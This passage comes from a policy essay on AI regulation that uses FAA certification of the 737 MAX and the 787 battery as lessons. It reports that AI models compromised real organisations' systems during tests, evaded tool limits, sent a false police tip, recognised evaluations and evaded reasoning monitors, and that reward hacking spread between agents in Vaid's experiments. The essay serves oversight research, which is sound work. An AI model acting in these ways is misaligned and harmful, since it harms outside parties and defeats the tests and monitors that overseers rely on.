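The threshold also misses capable models that need less computing power. *Certified Safe* compares Gopher, a leading 2021 model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with Mistral-7B, from 2023. Mistral-7B had one-fortieth as many parameters and scored better on a widely used test of knowledge. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need a quarter of that in two years, well below the threshold.

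Salvador would let the regulator also regulate smaller models with novel features, such as an unusual architecture or unusual expected capabilities. The exception is sensible, but it depends on somebody noticing the novel feature in a model that would otherwise be exempt.

### Comparing predictions with measurements

In Salvador's scheme, developers predict a model's capabilities at checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model from different stages of training, and give each prediction a range of tolerance. They can base predictions on earlier models and on scaling laws, which relate a model's general performance to the computing power and data used to train it.

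Suppose a developer predicts that a half-trained model will solve 35 to 45 percent of the problems on a hacking test, and it solves 58 percent. The developer would have to revise its later predictions and perhaps tighten security. If the new predictions were alarming enough, the regulator could pause training. Developers would have a reason to be accurate, because predicting too high would require expensive precautions and predicting too low could lead to a pause.

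This method is good at catching a known ability that develops faster than expected. It also works during training, before the public can use the model. But it can't detect an ability that none of the tests measure, and Salvador acknowledges that current forecasting methods may miss abilities that emerge suddenly. He would accept wide tolerance ranges for particularly novel models. A developer that predicted a score between 20 and 80 percent would rarely be wrong, but the regulator would learn little from the prediction.

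### Developers' own thresholds

The capability thresholds in developers' frameworks are another kind of trigger. A developer has full access to its model and can act quickly when the model reaches a threshold, but the developer also sets that threshold.

These thresholds work best for dangers that a developer has already described. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that the company's framework had so far come into force mainly because of serious misuse by people. As practice for possible future obligations, they examined a different danger, that models might act against their developers' intentions. They judged the risk of catastrophe from such actions very low but not negligible. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed the report.

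This was a useful step beyond the thresholds then in force. Nine months later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The incidents show why a threshold for catastrophic risk is a poor way to notice smaller failures. They don't refute the report's conclusion, because the harm was far short of a catastrophe.

### Incident reports

An incident report can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's disclosure that its models had reached Hugging Face's systems led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic found incidents it had missed, in which three models had compromised systems belonging to three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected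 to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search missed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic found it in August, in test runs the search had overlooked, while gathering records to share with METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious. Even a company with all the records took about seven months to find a break-in, so a regulator that waits for reports could learn of a new behaviour very late.

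Whether regulators receive a report also depends on what the rules count as an incident. A rule limited to deaths, injuries or large losses will miss many early warnings, as California's did with the Hugging Face incident, but a rule that covers every odd action could produce more reports than a small agency can review.

A regulator can reduce its dependence on companies by testing models itself. The UK's AI Security Institute ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 through a simulated hacking exercise 43 times and published its findings in August. In nine of those runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Those actions were possible because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which was then its standard practice.

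### Capabilities gained after training

All these triggers work poorly for abilities that appear after training. In 2022 researchers found that models could solve harder problems when prompted to work through them in steps. *Certified Safe* notes that capable existing models improved immediately, with no new training run for a regulator to review. Giving a model a tool can have a similar effect. A model that can only write text can draft a fraudulent invoice, and with access to email it can also send that invoice to 10,000 companies.

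Teams of agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, make testing even harder. Suppose a model breaks into a well-defended network once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who makes 200 attempts has about an 82 percent chance of seeing no successes. A user who runs 5,000 agents, each making one attempt, should expect about five successes. If the agents share what they learn, the number could be higher. The model and the computing power used to train it are the same in both cases.

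A rule modelled on section 105 would help with some of this. It could require developers to notify the regulator before they let a model act on live websites, spend money or work in large teams without a person approving each step. The regulator would reconsider the model at each of those points, even if nobody had retrained it. As with MCAS, the duty would depend on what the system could do, not on whether its developer thought it was new.

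Customers could still add tools the developer had never seen. Within privacy limits, the developer can watch for unusual activity when the model runs on its own computers, but it can't monitor copies that people have downloaded.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described a set of smaller incidents. During tests and internal use, the company's models exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data and evaded limits on a browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

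On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved killing. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the police notification went to spam and that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police criticised the company for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

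The incident was unusual because Anthropic had let a model choose and perform tasks on live websites unrelated to the company. Filling in a web form is not a new ability, and a better score on a hacking or biology test would not have predicted the incident. A trigger aimed at the largest training runs would also be a poor way to catch it, because Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models. A duty to disclose this use in advance could have prompted someone to ask what would happen when the model reached a police tip form.

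### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company described the changes it made in a November account of how it manages frontier risk. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can cut off the output of a model in training within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

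The pause is evidence that a developer can notice a problem during development and stop expensive work because of it. Anthropic had done something similar earlier in the year, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A regulator that examined models only just before public release would have been too late in both cases. One that relied on reports of death or injury would probably not have heard about OpenAI's model unless the company volunteered the information.

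Both companies had good reasons to act, including the attention earlier incidents had attracted. It is risky to assume that every developer will do the same when a rival is about to release a better model. Boeing also had excellent engineers and a great deal to lose from a crash, but these did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The value of checkpoint predictions depends on how often they are right. Developers could give a regulator their predictions before training and publish the measured results afterwards. If a developer sets ranges that it expects to be right 90% of the time, but only 60% of results fall inside them, the regulator should not rely on the predictions to decide which precautions a model needs. The regulator would also have to record how wide the ranges were and count the important abilities that no test had covered and that people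 discovered later. Many such abilities would be a serious problem even if every prediction had been accurate.

The most useful details in an incident report would be how long the action went undiscovered and who discovered it. The false police tip was discovered after 72 days and the January break-in after about seven months, but two cases can't establish what is typical. Regulators could get a better estimate by planting harmless test incidents in developers' records, with their agreement, and counting how many are found and how quickly.

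The FAA could publish how often its section 105 reviews lead it to reclassify a system as novel. If they almost never do, manufacturers may be identifying new features early, or the reviews may have become a formality. Outside experts could find out which by checking a sample of completed projects for changes that the FAA should have questioned.

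## Whether a sound requirement can be written before the tests exist

The FAA failed to recognise that MCAS, a familiar-looking function, was new, but it did recognise that the Boeing 787's batteries were. Boeing had announced them years in advance, and the FAA correctly identified the main danger in its special conditions. Two of the batteries still failed in January 2013 because Boeing relied on a test that did not resemble conditions on a real aircraft.

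### A requirement that named the danger

In September 2004 Boeing told the FAA that it planned to use two identical lithium-ion batteries on the 787, one as the main battery and the other to start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity. The FAA expected the 787 to be the first large airliner with permanently installed lithium-ion batteries, and it judged that its existing battery rules did not cover several ways these batteries could fail.

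The FAA understood the hazard. *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the first of the two failures, quotes an FAA issue paper from March 2006. In that paper, the FAA noted that lithium-ion batteries were much more prone than older types to thermal runaway, in which a cell's own heat drives further heating uncontrollably. In September 2007 the FAA issued nine special conditions, the second of which required a design that would rule out "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure".

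That wording is hard to fault, since it described the outcome the FAA wanted, left the engineering to Boeing, and did not depend on the industry standard RTCA was still writing. But people still had to decide what it meant in practice. Boeing and FAA representatives later testified that they had counted only failures in which a cell vented with both smoke and fire. They had also believed that only overcharging could cause an uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure, as the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) recounts. Boeing therefore concentrated on overcharging and designed the system to keep the probability of it below one in a billion flight hours. Investigators found no sign that the battery in the first incident had been overcharged.

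### One nail through one cell

Each 787 battery contains eight cells in a metal case. A manufacturing defect or a stray bit of metal can cause a short circuit inside a cell, which then overheats. Boeing most needed to know whether one overheating cell would make its neighbours overheat too.

GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the batteries, tested this in November 2006 by driving a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery to cause a short circuit. The cell heated up and vented smoke. The cells beside it got warmer but did not vent. Boeing concluded that an internal short circuit would at worst produce some smoke, which the aircraft's ventilation could handle.

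Boeing's certification plan therefore contained no test of an internal short circuit. The FAA approved the plan in January 2007, more than eight months before it issued the final special conditions. Boeing and the FAA could still have added a test, but they had already agreed on the tests by the time people commented on the draft conditions that spring.

The nail test was milder than real use in several ways. GS Yuasa did not electrically ground the battery case, although Boeing would on the aircraft. The test took place at roughly 10 to 15°C, the temperature of the equipment bay on a typical flight, but the battery's operating limit was 70°C. The battery was also an early version of the design. The companies told investigators that they had run other nail tests on whole batteries, but they had no records of them. A single trial proves very little, because even if the failure spread to other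 cells 95 percent of the time, one trial in 20 would show no spread.

Boeing's estimate of how often a cell would vent had a similar weakness. Boeing estimated one venting per 10 million flight hours, based on about 14,000 similar GS Yuasa cells in industrial use, none of which had vented. The NTSB found no documented analysis of whether use on an aircraft would be harder on the cells. When the two batteries failed, the worldwide fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours, so the actual rate was nearly 400 times the estimate.

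Even the 70°C limit was doubtful. Boeing had used the same limit as for the nickel-cadmium batteries in its other aircraft. Later tests showed that the 787's cells began to heat themselves at about 62°C, so a battery could be within its approved range and already be heating toward thermal runaway. Aviation standards contained no method for working out a safe limit for a lithium-ion cell.

During a test of the 787's electrical system in July 2009, one battery cell vented and its neighbours did not. A Boeing representative later cited this among the evidence that failures did not spread from cell to cell. The NTSB disagreed, because the test had a different purpose and did not examine what makes a failure spread.

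### The fires and the retests

On 7 January 2013, cleaners saw smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. A mechanic found flames at the auxiliary power unit's battery. The passengers and crew had already left, and one firefighter received a minor burn. Nine days later, the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 in flight, and the pilots made an emergency landing at Takamatsu. The FAA then grounded the 787s in the United States.

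In the Boston battery, a short circuit in one cell had spread to the other seven. Investigators in the United States and Japan repeated the nail test under different conditions to find out why GS Yuasa had not seen this.

| Nail test | Electrically grounded? | Starting temperature | Did the failure spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | Typical of a flight | No |
| NTSB, March 2014 | Yes, by a single wire | 11 to 14°C | No |
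| NTSB, March 2014 | No | 70°C | Yes, to every cell |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | No | 30°C | No |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes, with the charger connected | 30°C | Yes, to several cells |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes, with the charger connected | 70°C | Yes, to several cells |

In the NTSB's test, heat was enough to spread the failure even though the battery was not grounded. In the Japanese tests at 30°C, the failure spread only when the battery was connected roughly as it would be on the aircraft. GS Yuasa's test had included neither the heat nor the aircraft-like connection.

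The American test with a ground wire shows how hard it is to recreate the conditions of a real failure. The wire carried a heavy current until it burned through, and the failing cell welded itself to the battery case, but the failure did not spread. The set-up lacked some of the electrical connections on a real 787. The investigators knew exactly what had gone wrong and had more than a year to prepare, yet they could reproduce the Boston damage only piecemeal.

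The method of starting the short circuit mattered too. In another set of tests, investigators compared driving in a nail, denting the cell and heating it with a pad. Peak temperatures at the same spot on the cell ranged from about 240 to 375°C, and the heating pad produced the highest. In 2014, researchers still had not agreed on which method best imitated a real failure, so the FAA could not have looked up the right test in 2007. But it could have demanded a more severe test than GS Yuasa's, or treated the spread of a failure as possible until Boeing had properly ruled it out.

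Waiting for the industry standard would not have solved the problem. RTCA published DO-311, its standard for rechargeable lithium batteries, in 2008. It includes tests in which a battery is deliberately abused, but it does not cover every aspect of installing a battery on an aircraft, according to the NTSB. Boeing, GS Yuasa and Thales, the French company responsible for the battery system, all had members on the drafting committee, so the standard was written in part by people who believed that failures did not spread.

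### Outside experts and a revised standard

By 2000, researchers on a US government programme for car batteries had already found that an internal short circuit could cause thermal runaway that might spread between cells. The FAA relied mainly on Boeing's expertise to choose the tests and did not consult these researchers.

In May 2014 the NTSB recommended that the FAA set up a panel of independent experts, where practicable, to advise on how to test new technology. The NTSB wanted the panel to start as early as possible, because manufacturers settle their designs years before approval and changing them afterward is expensive. It also asked for a test that would force one cell into thermal runaway, with the battery installed as it would be on the aircraft, under the conditions likely to produce the worst result.

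That August, the FAA replied that it was working with RTCA to add such a test to DO-311. Until the revision was ready, it would use issue papers to tell manufacturers which tests it would accept. It had so far only arranged internal meetings about the expert panel. The NTSB considered this acceptable progress but worried that a standard for batteries would still not cover the aircraft around them.

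GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, dates the revised DO-311 to 19 December 2017, almost five years after the Boston fire. The committee had to settle questions as basic as which cells to exempt. It had proposed exempting very small cells, those that store less than 2 watt-hours, and some commenters wanted to raise the limit to 5. *Lithium Ion Thermal Runaway* (Karp, 2017) describes tests of whether the higher limit would be safe. A related standard for non-rechargeable batteries appeared the same year. According to an FAA presentation, it required a thermal runaway test in the worst-case position.

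Part of the revised standard no longer suits newer designs. SAE's *ARP7131 Verification Process for Thermal Runaway Mitigation* (2024) sets out a different way to verify the much larger batteries that drive electric aircraft, in place of DO-311's test, which disables the battery's protections. The basic requirement is still to contain a runaway.

The expert panels took longer than the standard. In February 2022 the FAA (2022) expanded its use of Technical Advisory Boards, which are groups of safety experts, and encouraged setting them up early in a project. This is close to what the accident investigators had proposed almost eight years before, although the boards include FAA staff as well as outside experts.

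### The same requirement with a better test

Before the 787 could fly again, Boeing had to redesign its battery and show that the new version met the same special conditions. It added insulation between the cells and put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure, with a duct to carry heat and gas out of the aircraft. This time, the tests Boeing described were consistent with what the NTSB later recommended.

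In January 2014, one cell vented in the new battery of a 787 at Tokyo's Narita airport, and the other seven did not. The same special conditions had covered both the earlier battery that burned and the new one that contained a failure, which is good evidence that the main problem was the means of compliance rather than the wording of the conditions. The comparison isn't perfect, because the steel enclosure went further than the special conditions required, and Boeing might have added it after two fires whatever the rules were.

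The FAA's special conditions on radio interference left less room for an inadequate test. They typically let a manufacturer expose its electronics to a field of 100 volts per metre across a wide range of frequencies, without counting any shielding from the aircraft's structure. That made the laboratory test harsher than real conditions in at least one respect, whereas GS Yuasa's nail test was gentler than real conditions. A harsher test is much safer when nobody knows exactly what real conditions will be like.

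A regulator can therefore write a sound requirement before the tests are settled, but it shouldn't treat the choice of test as a minor detail. For each requirement, it could ask the developer to list how the proposed test differs from real use and explain whether each difference makes failure more or less likely. For the 787, the list would have been worrying, because the test was run only once, without grounding or high temperatures. The accident investigators similarly recommended that the FAA trace each special condition to the assumptions and tests behind it. They thought the lack of such links had probably contributed to the missing test.

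### Tests that a model can recognise

Aviation's software standards already distinguish evidence from sufficient evidence. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that evidence is sufficient only when it demonstrates the claimed property under the conditions in which the claim applies. The nail test therefore supported claims only about a cool, ungrounded battery.

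AI evaluations often have the same weakness. Levy and Perl cite research, co-written by Perl, in which 5 to 20 percent of the time, a small change to the format of a harmful request changed whether leading language models complied. A model that refuses 500 dangerous requests may still comply with some of them if a user adds a line break. Evaluators can reduce this problem by varying the wording of each request, much as engineers can repeat a battery test at several temperatures.

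A model is harder to test if it may recognise the test. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 review, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would, but evaluators can no longer assume so.

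Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1 percent of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, evaluators will measure a failure rate of 0.1 percent. Running more tests will make that estimate more precise, but it will still be ten times too low. Evaluators need tests that the model can't tell from ordinary work, perhaps built from real tasks with the private details removed. They also need to compare the results with what monitoring finds after release.

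Volkswagen's engineers designed its cars to behave differently in the laboratory. An AI model might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, so a requirement that forbids developers from cheating on tests would not be enough.

### Rules about process and rules about results

Regulators can avoid these difficulties by setting rules for how a company works instead of what its product does. A process standard might require a developer to keep records, assign responsibility for risks and review its tests. EN 18286, the EU's first harmonised AI standard, is one example. A standards body can write this kind of standard without knowing how to measure a dangerous capability, and it will still make sense for the next model.

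A company can follow a good process and still reach the wrong answer. Boeing had a certification plan, a formal safety assessment and several rounds of review by its own authorised representatives and FAA engineers, but no one caught the mistaken assumption that a failure would stay in one battery cell.

Levy and Perl complain that current AI standards are almost all about process, and they want standards that specify what a system must be able to do. In their formula, δ stands for a public authority's maximum failure rate. The developer lists the conditions that might cause a failure, estimates how often the system will meet each one (its weight, w) and measures how often the system fails in that condition (p). The weighted total must not exceed the limit:

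w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ ≤ δ

They apply this to an automatic braking system that has to recognise pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens and ordinary electronic noise. Suppose the limit is one failure per million hours of driving. The numbers below are invented.

| Condition | Share of driving hours | Failures per million hours in that condition | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
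| Glare | 5% | 4 | 0.2 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 30 | 0.3 |
| Electronic noise | 100% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The total is 0.8, so the system passes. In a sunnier place, where drivers face glare 15 percent of the time, the total rises to 1.2 and the same system fails. The formula is useful because it requires the developer to state assumptions such as the share of hours with glare, which an authority can check against weather records.

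However, the total leaves out any condition that nobody lists. If Boeing had used the formula for its battery, it would probably have left out a short circuit in a grounded battery at 70°C, and a calculation that looked rigorous would have given the wrong answer.

Checking a very strict limit also takes an enormous number of tests. Levy and Perl calculate how many using a statistical result called Hoeffding's inequality. To be 99 percent confident that an estimated failure rate is no more than t below the true rate, a tester needs about 2.3/t² samples. A margin of one percentage point takes about 23,000 samples, which is manageable for software that ranks job applicants. For the braking system, Levy and Perl suggest a limit of one in a billion. A margin that small takes 2.3 billion billion samples, or about 73,000 years of testing at a million images a second. They acknowledge that the inequality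 is conservative, but a regulator would need a much more efficient method or a looser limit.

The approach is weakest for the systems that most concern regulators of frontier AI. Its statistical tool assumes that a model's confidence scores follow a bell curve once the data have been suitably transformed, but the scores of language models often don't when the input contains random typing errors. In one comparison, the tool's estimates were still within about 0.2 percentage points of the true figure, but its formal guarantee no longer held. Levy and Perl recommend provisional safeguards and closer human oversight where the method does not yet work.

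### The argument over perplexity

AI companies disagree about whether a single number could show when a model needs stronger safeguards. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web reported that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

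Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Suppose a model gave the next three words in a document probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying the inverses gives 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, and the cube root of 64 is 4. The model's perplexity on those words is therefore 4, so it was about as uncertain as someone choosing at random among four equally likely words.

It is an attractive yardstick because anyone with access to a model's predictions can calculate it quickly, and developers can track it throughout training. Evaluators don't have to guess which dangerous skill will appear next. Unlike the nail test, it also gives the same result each time on the same text.

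Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning if used as a limit. The last objection is especially important because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it much better at predicting text. A company at the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable with little change in their perplexity.

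Kaplan has the stronger argument if perplexity is the only trigger, because perplexity, like the computing power used in training, stays the same when a model gains new tools or joins a team. Perplexity could still be one of several triggers, alongside computing power and tests of particular skills. Even with a perfect trigger, a company would know only when it had to prove that its safeguards worked, and it would still need a test to prove that they did.

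### A draft special condition for teams of agents

Teams of AI agents are a good case for trying out the lessons of the 787, because there is now some evidence of how they behave but no settled test for approving them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that cheating can spread from one agent to another, based on 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

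Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so that every correct solution would fail it. The agent was not allowed to write code that merely satisfied the faulty test, and was instructed to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Agents based on one OpenAI model, working alone, cheated 7 percent of the time. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that an automatic check had accepted the result, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent when they could see only honest work.

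A regulator that tested this model alone might reasonably approve it. But in a team of 16, if each agent independently has a 7 percent chance of cheating, there is about a 69 percent chance that at least one will. If the automatic check accepts that agent's work and everyone else sees it, about 14 of the other 15 could follow. Testing a single agent misses this because evaluators have removed the connection that lets the failure spread.

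Of 68 lone agents told that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and were not told this. A better test of single agents would therefore have caught some of the problem, but it would still have missed the influence of teammates. In another experiment, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent.

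Here is how a regulator might turn these findings into a special condition. The text is an illustration, and no regulator has proposed it.

| Part | Draft text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any model offered for use in teams whose members can read one another's work | Agents need to see a violation to copy it |
| Requirement | A violation by one agent must not spread to others | It states the outcome and leaves the method open, as the FAA did for the 787 battery |
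| Test conditions | Use the shared records, automatic checks and instructions that customers will use, at the largest permitted team size | One sentence in the instructions greatly changed the results |
| Planted violation | Plant a violation, and label it accepted in some runs and rejected in others | In one of Vaid's experiments, 34 percent cheated even after a reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats they saw |
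| Limit | Show with 95 percent confidence that no more than 1 percent of agents copy it | The regulator has to choose a number and defend it |
| Retesting | Repeat the test after any change to team size, shared memory or the way the system accepts work | The result applies only to the conditions tested |

The limit determines how much testing the developer has to do. To support a limit of 1 percent, it would need 299 independent runs without a violation. In the experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat, but this shows only that its true violation rate is probably below about 3.5 percent. Repeated runs of the same problem would also provide less evidence than runs of different problems.

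The regulator could instead require particular safeguards. Vaid suggests that a system accept work only after it passes tests the agents can't see, and that warnings from honest agents reach the team before the system accepts anything. The evidence for early warnings is good. In one experiment where the system had not labelled the cheat as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted a cheat, a warning helped much less, and 82 percent still cheated. Hidden tests are a sensible idea, but the experiments did not try them, so a regulator that made them compulsory would not know how well they worked.

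Approving a model for every kind of teamwork on this evidence would also be unwise. Vaid cites other researchers who found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and most of the agents used a single model. A team that processes invoices has no visible test to cheat on, but it might learn to cheat from something less obvious, such as a payment that went through without the required signature. The regulator would have to find that out before it could design a test for accounting teams.

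## How long the interim lasts and what ends it

A special condition for teams of agents would cover one model at a time until a general rule or standard replaced it, which could take many years. The FAA wrote special conditions on radio interference for about two decades before it adopted a general rule. The EU asked for AI standards in 2023, and only one has legal effect so far.

### The AI Act timetable

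The Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, so the drafters spent their first year working from a text that kept changing. In September 2024, a month after the Act came into force, the two bodies reported significant delays.

About a dozen European Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman that they had found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. Such problems are hard to fix late, because moving a requirement from one standard to another means reopening both.

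The original deadline passed in April 2025 without a finished standard. In June, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request and set a new deadline of 31 August, less than ten weeks away. CEN-CENELEC had already said the standards would not be ready until 2026, as Kroet reported in April, so the new deadline was unrealistic from the start.

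That autumn the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC intervened twice, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). On 30 September they stopped JTC 21 from starting projects outside the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. Two weeks later they asked for small groups of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and allowed the committee to skip final votes. The boards wanted the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC.

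ETUC's December edition gives the committee's plans at that point, most of which were then delayed again. The Slovenian editions of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on logging, and *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity, are dated 1 July 2026 and are still drafts.

| Subject | Plan in late 2025 | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Public enquiry until 22 January 2026 | The standard took legal effect on 14 October |
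| Logging, transparency and human oversight | A single draft, out for enquiry on 23 January 2026 | A draft on logging alone appeared in the summer |
| Accuracy and robustness | A single draft, out for enquiry on 11 February 2026 | Two separate projects, each with an official starting date of 4 August |
| Cybersecurity | A new draft by Christmas 2025, with comments resolved by the end of January | The standard was still a draft in the summer |

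The quality management standard, EN 18286, went through a formal vote despite the new shortcut, according to CEN-CENELEC. In early December it was still the only AI Act standard that gave companies a presumption of conformity.

EN 18286 took 349 days to go from the start of its public enquiry to legal effect. At that pace, a standard on accuracy would have to go out for enquiry by 18 December 2026 to be in force when the postponed duties begin on 2 December 2027. The accuracy project is unlikely to meet that deadline because it officially started in August, although the drafters can reuse work from the earlier combined draft. The standards on logging and cybersecurity are more likely to be ready in time. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to renew it before the standards bodies finish.

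### Why the drafting was slow

Adam Leon Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries in JTC 21, arguing about working methods and participation rules as well as the standards. Around 200 people registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. By then, the group working on risk management was reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider its draft. At 15 minutes each, the requests would take more than 100 hours of meetings, and risk management is one of ten subjects on which the Commission had asked for standards.

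Size and consensus rules can't be the whole explanation, because the group that wrote EN 18286 worked under the same rules and agreed on its draft unanimously. It had an easier subject. Companies have used quality management standards for decades, so the group could adapt an established practice to the AI Act.

There was much less to adapt for subjects such as accuracy and bias. Smith points out that the EU asked for standards in areas with no existing state of the art. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards also requires tests that are reproducible and leave no room for arbitrary choices. For the hiring software, the committee would have to choose what to compare the rankings with and how to handle jobs with few applicants. Researchers normally settle questions like these over several years before a standards body writes down the answer, but JTC 21 had to settle them while writing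 the standards.

It also lacked technical experts. Commission representatives in Copenhagen attributed the delays largely to this shortage, and the group drafting the standard on datasets was still appealing for contributions. The EU has tried to help through its StandICT programme, which has given more than €7 million to over 900 experts across all digital standards, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. That averages less than €8,000 per expert, which is useful for travel and a few weeks' work but unlikely to attract someone who could earn a salary at an AI company.

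The standards also depend on one another. The cybersecurity group had to agree with the other groups on who would cover what before it showed its draft to the Commission in late 2025. The Commission then asked for so many improvements that the group began a comprehensive rewrite. European work on logging ran alongside an international standard led by ISO and IEC, which had its own ballots and timetable.

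The Commission now intends to check each requested standard before its public enquiry. The check should prevent the worst outcome, in which the committee spends a year on comments and votes and the Commission then refuses to cite the result. But it also adds a step before the public sees a draft.

### Objections to the shortcuts

Several members of JTC 21 opposed the October 2025 measures, which they warned could weaken consensus and cause serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). The fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, which are among the subjects where experts disagree most and where a mistake could affect people's rights.

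The boards replied that each draft would still go to the relevant working group for final comments and then to public enquiry. The committee's chair also took the objections into account when drawing up a plan for carrying out the measures. These are real protections, but a working group that sees a nearly finished text under a tight deadline has less influence than one that writes it.

There is little sign that the measures saved much time. The only standard with legal effect had an agreed draft before the boards finished their October meeting, and it still went to a final vote. Skipping the final vote saves months at the end of the process, but most of the other standards were stuck near the beginning. The small drafting groups were a better response to that problem, but the boards staffed them with experts already active on the committee, which did nothing about the shortage of experts.

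### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 that large companies dominated the AI standards process. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants among them, and the committee's minutes and working documents.

The Commission answered that it didn't have the affiliations. CEN-CENELEC's internal platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert. The code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal, without permission, who said what or whom another participant works for. On the drafts, the Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, and that the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling that the public has a right to see harmonised standards does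 not apply until then.

The Commission also cited a survey of JTC 21 in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the survey was a questionnaire and the Commission has no official statistics to check it against. The "independent" experts may also include consultants with industry clients, and the complaint was partly meant to find out whether they do.

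Organizations other than companies also help run the standards work. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that produced EN 18286. Trade unions and consumer groups also take part, with EU funding, but the average of €366,000 a year that the trade union confederation receives is for all its standards work, not just AI.

On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent. This need not slow the drafting, because publishing existing participants' employers and clients would not add comments to resolve. It might save time later, since critics would have less reason to challenge a finished standard over who wrote it.

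### Other late standards in Europe

The AI standards are not unusually late for the EU. The nearest precedent is the cybersecurity rules for radio equipment such as smartwatches, baby monitors and home routers. The rules were due to apply in August 2024. The Commission requested standards in August 2022, but the drafters needed more time, so the EU postponed the rules by a year. The standards, EN 18031, gained legal effect in January 2025, about six months before the new date.

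Until then, manufacturers had no harmonised standard for some of their cybersecurity duties. According to Smith, nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body (an independent organisation designated by an EU state) instead of assessing their own products. The standards also had restrictions. For example, a manufacturer gets no presumption of conformity for the relevant requirement if its product lets users go without a password.

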